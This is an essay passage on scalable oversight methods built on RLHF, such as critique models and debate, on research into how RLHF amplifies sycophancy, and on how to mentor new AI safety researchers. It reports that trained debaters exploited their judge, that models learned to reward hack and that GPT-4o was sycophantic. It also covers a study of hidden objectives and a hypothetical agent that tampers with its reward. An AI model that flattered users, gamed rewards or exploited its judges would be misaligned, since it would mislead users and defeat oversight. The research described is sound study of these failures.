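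Most of these experiments used debate only to judge answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) also used it to train the model that produced them. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model rates the answers instead of people. In the debate version, one model proposes a solution, another criticizes it, the first replies, and a judge decides. Carro and colleagues call the study the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking compared with standard RLAIF. They also cite another 2026 experiment in which training with debate improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

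### How much of this needed RLHF?

| Work | Founding RLHF authors who took part | Use of RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2021 | All seven of its authors: Wu, Ouyang, Ziegler, Stiennon, Lowe, Leike, Christiano | Trained the summarizer |
| Saunders and colleagues, 2022 | Wu, Ouyang, Leike | None; supervised fine-tuning only |
| Burns and colleagues, 2023 | Leike, Wu | No reinforcement learning; one of three tests used ChatGPT's preference data |
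| McAleese and colleagues, 2024 | Leike | Trained the critic |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | None | No new training |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | None | No new training |

Christiano's claim that harder methods would reuse the parts of RLHF holds for the book summarizer and CriticGPT. Both teams largely followed the procedure the Reflection team had used with Reddit posts. The other four projects mainly needed capable models. Even in debate, the three pairs that benefited were the most capable that Elasky and colleagues tested. This fits Christiano's admission that he had expected such methods to work with much smaller models. The 2026 experiments also used commercial models that had already been post-trained, so RLHF may have helped by enabling them to follow instructions and argue a case.

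McAleese and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much initial training to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT, which had extra training in writing critiques. The figure is a simple extrapolation from a trend. Because ChatGPT had also been through RLHF, the estimate measures the value of training specifically for critiques, not of RLHF in general. Without the planted bugs, the critics did far worse, probably because contractors disagreed more often about which critique was better.

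None of the six papers reports using its method to train a publicly available model. Burns and colleagues said their methods were not ready for that. McAleese and colleagues wanted to train one model with help from CriticGPT and another without it, but this was too expensive, so they assumed catching more bugs would lead to a better model. Companies may have adopted such methods later.

Developers already use a simpler related method, in which AI models rate answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against written principles, and Elasky and colleagues cite the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among those that use ratings from language models. But critiques and debate were meant to help people see what they would have missed, and an AI rater that replaces a person doesn't do that.

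### What RLHF did to the models' behaviour

RLHF fixed some ordinary faults. InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3 and made things up less often, although supervised fine-tuning deserves some of the credit. In July 2023, Stephen Casper and 31 co-authors surveyed RLHF's remaining problems in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They traced these problems to the human raters, the reward model and the final training. They argued that better practice could solve some of them, but that others, such as people's inability to judge difficult work, would need something beyond RLHF.

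At the time, much of this was a list of things that could go wrong. CriticGPT has since helped people find faults in real training data that raters had called "flawless", and researchers now understand much better how RLHF can make a model sycophantic, so that it agrees with users when they are wrong.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, started from the standard objective, which rewards high scores and penalizes drift from the starting model. If training works perfectly, the new probability of an answer y to a prompt x is proportional to

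ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

As in the 2019 work, ρ is the starting model's probability, r is the reward and β is the size of the penalty for drifting from that model. Suppose a user states a false belief, the starting model agrees with it 30% of the time, and β is 1. If the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point higher than every correction, agreement rises to about 54%, because 0.3 × 2.72 is 0.82 and 0.82/(0.82 + 0.7) is 0.54. If the reward model scores agreement one point lower, agreement falls to about 14%. So RLHF can make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on which answers the reward model scores higher.

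Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others. Overall, a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the supervised model it came from. Companies' private reward models may be better or worse than the public ones.

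The problem comes from raters' preferences. Raters may like an answer because it is supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore suspect that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, though they have not tested this. If they are right, InstructGPT's use of contractors to rate answers to customers' prompts was safer in this respect than learning from users' reactions to their own conversations.

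In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. Shapira and colleagues cite a report in which OpenAI blamed such problems on giving too much weight to short-term signals of what people liked. The update was both a commercial and an alignment failure, so safety researchers and the company had the same reason to fix it.

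### Easier to study, or harder to see?

Christiano argued that failures like these are easier to study once RLHF exists, and the work on sycophancy supports him. Because a reward model scores every answer, Shapira and colleagues could measure on which questions the reward favoured agreement and predict how the model's behaviour would change. They could also calculate the smallest correction to the reward that would prevent an increase in agreement, though they haven't tried it in training and the correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement. Christiano also suggested letting a weak judge supervise a model and then checking the results against a better standard. Burns and colleagues used a variant of this method, as did Elasky and colleagues.

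But studying a failure doesn't stop companies from repeating it. Researchers had documented sycophancy by 2022, three years before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update. OpenAI probably withdrew the update so quickly because people could see the sycophancy.

The "flawless" answers are better evidence for the critics' worry that RLHF removes the visible problems and leaves the rest. A contractor had found nothing wrong with these answers, and ordinary RLHF would have taught the model to produce more like them. People discovered the faults only because another OpenAI team had built a critic model to look for them. That team also relied on RLHF, so in this case the method contributed to both the problem and its discovery.

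Neither side can yet show what happens on tasks truly beyond human judgement. In all these experiments somebody could find the right answer, because contractors had read the book, planted the bug or had access to the solution. Researchers need such an answer to measure whether supervision worked, and nobody will have one for the systems that most worried Christiano and Leike.

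## What the dispute implies for mentoring new safety researchers

Mentors have to give advice before anyone knows whether methods like RLHF will work on tasks that people can't judge. Some experienced people tell newcomers to practise on current models inside an AI company. Others would leave RLHF to product teams and give trainees the problems it doesn't solve. Still others want safety-minded people to avoid any work that makes models easier to sell.

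### Practising on current models inside a company

In 2021, after Christiano had left OpenAI, someone asked him whether people interested in alignment should still apply there, and he was tentatively enthusiastic. He saw a reasonable chance that alignment would fail because people did a poor job "during crunch time" rather than because the problem was extremely hard. He thought the best protection was strong teams that were already applying the best methods to the newest models and had built up goodwill. Even if alignment did need big new ideas, he thought companies would need such teams to test and adopt them. He added that he no longer knew the company as well, and named DeepMind, Google and ARC as other options.

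Hilton was more emphatic in August 2022, when he called OpenAI "a great place to work to reduce existential risk from AI". He listed seven teams whose work seemed useful, including reinforcement learning and human data as well as alignment. He also thought OpenAI should put more of its effort into alignment. Hilton worked there at the time, and Sam Altman and Mira Murati had reviewed a draft, though he said the views were his own.

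This advice assumes that people can learn about the failures that matter by studying current models. In the discussion under Hilton's post, some alignment researchers replied that models would seem fine early on and fail in the worst ways only later, so a trainee might never see such a failure. Others expected to see plenty of examples in time but doubted that anyone would know how to fix them. The cheating and lying that Leike described in models from early 2025 suggest that at least some serious failures appear early enough to study.

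Neither Christiano nor Hilton is known to have repeated the advice recently. Hilton has since left OpenAI and publicly challenged its conduct. Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026, which suggests that he still sees value in influencing the company from within, although a board member's job is very different from a trainee's. Leike, who in 2023 recommended companies as places to do alignment research, still works at one.

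### Leaving RLHF to product teams

Some time before ChatGPT, a LessWrong reader argued the opposite in a discussion with Sam Marks. The reader said AI companies would obviously train their models on human feedback because their products needed it, and safety researchers were worried because they expected this to be insufficient. Safety researchers should therefore use their limited time to find out where it would fail, and let capabilities researchers get the basic method working. The reader was only trying out the argument and claimed no firm opinion.

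Marks, who described himself as a newcomer and not an active researcher, accepted it as a general rule but added exceptions. RLHF research might be important enough to work on even if others were doing it. Safety researchers might also try versions that companies wouldn't, such as Redwood's attempt to get a model's error rate extremely low. By 2025 Marks was working on a problem that RLHF doesn't solve, as first author of the study of hidden objectives that Ziegler co-wrote.

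Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave similar advice in mid-2022. Like Christiano, she thought early work on human feedback had been worthwhile because debate and similar methods depended on it. She also considered training on human feedback a realistic baseline for judging those methods, and better than training AI only on rewards that a program can compute, such as those for winning games or proving theorems.

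But she guessed that people focused on safety should no longer spend much time refining it, for example by finding ways to learn from fewer human judgements. The practitioners she had spoken to largely agreed. She pointed to OpenAI's work on critiques as a step in a better direction.

The case for leaving basic RLHF to companies is stronger now that so many use it. But developers have moved towards rewards that a program can compute, which Cotra considered worse than human feedback, so a trainee might still do useful safety work by studying what those rewards miss. Cotra isn't known to have updated her advice for this change.

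### Avoiding work that makes models easier to sell

Habryka's criticism of RLHF implies that a mentor should talk some people out of working on it. If he was right that a forceful argument would have kept Schulman away from the method, mentors have real influence over people who care about safety. But those people are also the most likely to look for a method's dangers while they build it, and a company may replace them with someone who doesn't. Habryka is not known to have said how he would advise trainees today.

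Other critics think people should not work at the leading AI companies at all. They argue that no company has described a workable way to align AI that is smarter than people, and that one more researcher won't change this. They also warn that researchers who make an important discovery at a company may have signed an agreement not to take it elsewhere. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* criticizes 80,000 Hours for advertising jobs at these companies in a way that makes the companies look more careful than they have been.

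80,000 Hours' advice is more cautious than that criticism suggests. Its overall recommendation in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) is "it's complicated". The article encourages people to consider jobs in safety research, governance and information security, but advises them against most other roles, including building more capable models, marketing and sales, unless they trust the company enough to feel very good about helping it succeed.

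80,000 Hours cites RLHF as an alignment technique that has arguably also sped up AI development, but guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall. It also rejects the excuse that someone else would do a harmful job anyway, because a company usually offers the job to the person it expects to do it best.

This advice draws on three surveys of people whom 80,000 Hours considers experts, but parts of it are old. As of September 2026, the advice was listed as last substantially updated in August 2024. 80,000 Hours says that fine-tuning probably speeds up progress less than building larger models does, but it made that judgement before the move to large-scale reinforcement learning in 2025. It also discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

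In a newer page, *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours tells people who already work at these companies that they have rare influence and may soon lose it. Two of its three examples, all from OpenAI, are people who had left: Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project. A company job can therefore be useful preparation for work elsewhere, if the person leaves.

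### Christiano's test for a project

All of this advice is about where to work or which field to enter, but a mentor usually has to judge one project. The test that Christiano set in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, his 2023 defence of the method, is more useful for that, because it asks which important failure the project helps with. Earlier research gives examples of the four kinds of work he most wanted to see:

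- **Preventing rare or unforeseen failures.** Redwood's filter for violent fiction is one example. Christiano suggested that researchers could also study the problem by deliberately training models on very little data.
- **Getting correct answers that judges can't easily check.** OpenAI's critique models gave judges better tools. Researchers can also train a model on questions with known answers and see whether it stays accurate on others.
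- **Getting models to use what they know.** Saunders and colleagues found models that could tell an answer was flawed but did not identify the flaw.
- **Producing dangerous behaviour on a small scale.** The model that Marks and his colleagues trained to exploit reward models is one case.

The test is more permissive than Cotra's advice. Christiano still tentatively favoured straightforward improvements to RLHF, such as feedback that combines human and AI judgement.

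A project can also pass the test and still advance capabilities. One reader illustrated this objection to small-scale examples of dangerous behaviour with a story about two researchers. Alice trains an agent that learns to tamper with the source of its reward. She adds a penalty for getting close to doing so, and it stops. Bob replies that her fix won't work on a more capable agent, which could collect harmless-looking knowledge and only later combine it into a plan. To test this, Alice would need a more capable agent. A mentor should therefore ask how much capability an experiment needs, as well as which failure it addresses.

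### A trainee who wants to improve a reward model

Suppose a trainee has three months and wants to improve a public reward model so that it matches people's choices in 75% of new comparisons, up from 70%.

The plan doesn't yet specify a failure. "Accuracy" here means agreement with raters, who often disagree with each other. Suppose two raters agree 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's contractors did, and each has the same independent chance of departing from the majority view on every comparison. Even a model that always predicted the majority view would then match a single rater only about 84% of the time, because 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. Worse, if raters prefer flattery, a more accurate reward model will reward flattery more reliably.

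The trainee could choose a narrower aim. For example, they could write 200 factual questions in which the user states a mistaken belief, and have the reward model score two answers to each, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects the mistake. Suppose the model prefers the agreeing answer for 70 questions, or 35%, which is within the range that Shapira and colleagues found. The trainee would then try to reduce the 70 to below 20 without making the model worse at ordinary comparisons.

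The trainee could also test the model on code that raters approved despite planted bugs. Since the trainee knows where the bugs are, they can judge what is correct without relying on the raters' approval.

| Aim | Failure it addresses | Who would probably do it anyway | Who might want the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise accuracy from 70% to 75% | None named | Product teams at most AI companies | Mainly post-training teams |
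| Stop rewarding agreement with mistakes | Sycophancy | Companies, at least when users notice the flattery | Post-training and safety teams |
| Stop rewarding bugs that raters miss | Approval of faulty work that people can't easily judge | Fewer product teams, because customers may not notice either | Safety teams and outside evaluators |

The middle project passes Christiano's test, but companies already have a reason to do it, as OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o showed. A safety trainee has the strongest case for choosing the project on hidden bugs, but it is also the hardest of the three, and OpenAI's work on CriticGPT shows that company safety teams may do it first.

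The trainee would learn much the same engineering from all three projects. When Christiano advertised for colleagues in 2020, he listed tasks such as maintaining code for experiments, working out why a model was learning badly, and organizing the work of about 70 people who supplied training data. The projects on sycophancy and bugs would also teach them to notice when a rising score is misleading.

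Employers' comments support giving judgement more weight than technique in mentoring. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what they needed. MATS described "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance, as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. Employers also expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, as AI does more of that work.

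The leading AI companies separate research on safety methods from building those methods into products. According to MATS, they rely heavily on their existing engineers for the product work, because a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. A trainee who has built a slightly better reward model is therefore not an obvious hire for a product team, and may have a better chance at a research job that needs specific expertise. But MATS based its findings on a small sample of interviews and presented them as impressions, not measurements.

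### What a mentor can and cannot decide

A mentor can choose the problem, or at least refuse a bad one. The mentor can also ask the trainee to write down, before starting, which failure the project addresses and which result would show progress. For the sycophancy project, that result would be a drop in the number of questions on which the reward model prefers the agreeing answer. If only general accuracy has improved after six weeks, they should stop or change the method. Without such a rule, a trainee can easily drift into working on whichever measure is easiest to improve.

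Mentors also influence what employers hear about trainees. MATS found that employers gave little weight to generic academic references but a lot to a careful assessment from a known safety researcher. A mentor can use such an assessment to credit a trainee for abandoning a misleading measure, even if the project produced no paper. Senior researchers have time for only a few trainees, so it makes little sense to spend that time teaching something a product team would pay people to learn.

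Mentors have little control over pay, computing power or company priorities. 80,000 Hours warns that high salaries and rewards for staying longer keep some people in jobs they think they should leave. It has also heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try out for other roles. Hilton wrote in 2022 that researchers at OpenAI largely chose the research directions, while its leaders controlled staff and resources. Leike's complaints about computing power in 2024 showed how much that control mattered.

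Commercial priorities also affect which jobs exist. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found a fast increase in openings for people who bring products to market. Job adverts are only a rough guide to a company's priorities, but these suggest that a trainee's team may have to compete with sales for money and attention.

A mentor can still prepare someone for these pressures. 80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends outside the company, staying in touch with other people who work on safety, and saving enough money to be able to quit. It also tells people to act if their role changes and no longer has the effect they wanted. The mentor and trainee could agree in advance what kind of change would call for action.

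### Where safety trainees have gone

Several people have tallied what alumni of training programmes go on to do. The largest of these programmes, MATS, had about 446 alumni by January 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

| Who counted | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | 72 alumni, or 46% of those from its first four programmes | 49% worked on alignment or control, 29% did independent alignment research and 1.4% worked on capabilities |
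| MATS, 2025 survey | 123 alumni, of whom the analysis used 106 | Most worked at AI safety organizations |
| An independent researcher | 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS | About 30, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams |
| The founder of ML4Good, a training programme | About 400 of its alumni | About 150 worked in AI safety |

These figures suggest that few trainees go straight into capabilities research, but the evidence is limited. The 1.4% is one person. MATS first reported 7%, then corrected it after finding that it had counted two people who had not finished the programme in the period covered. Two others answered too late for the main results, and including them would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. More than half of the alumni did not answer, and people who had left safety research may have been less interested in replying.

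The 2025 survey has the same problem, as MATS acknowledged. Its analysis is also inconsistent. The share at AI safety organizations ranges from 83% to 100% by cohort in a table, but from 50% to 80% or more in the summary. The independent researcher avoided missing replies by looking at people's profiles, but used AI tools to extract the data and judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety.

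Someone from MATS has since said that, in its longer-term career data, eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. That would put about 11% of those alumni in capabilities, a much larger share than in the 2024 survey.

A programme could lose many trainees to capabilities research and still shift the balance towards safety. One supporter of MATS imagined a field with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme trained 1,000 more people and half went to each side, the ratio would fall from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1. A critic replied that some alignment work should count as capabilities research, because it only makes current models reliable enough to release and won't help with much more capable ones. Counting alumni can't settle that disagreement, because a trainee who improves a chatbot's reward model could be counted on either side.

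The surveys give some evidence that mentors matter. In 2024, 72% of the alumni told MATS that mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same about the other trainees. The mentors who helped least generally had very little time or less experience. In 2025, when MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped their careers, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference.

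Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field. Over 60% named a specific project that recruits or trains people for AI safety as one of the most important influences on their path, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. But a survey of people already in the field leaves out those who tried such a project and went elsewhere.

None of these counts compares trainees with similar applicants who were turned away, or records which problem each trainee worked on first. So nobody can yet say whether people who start on reward models are more likely to end up in product work than people who start on debate or interpretability.
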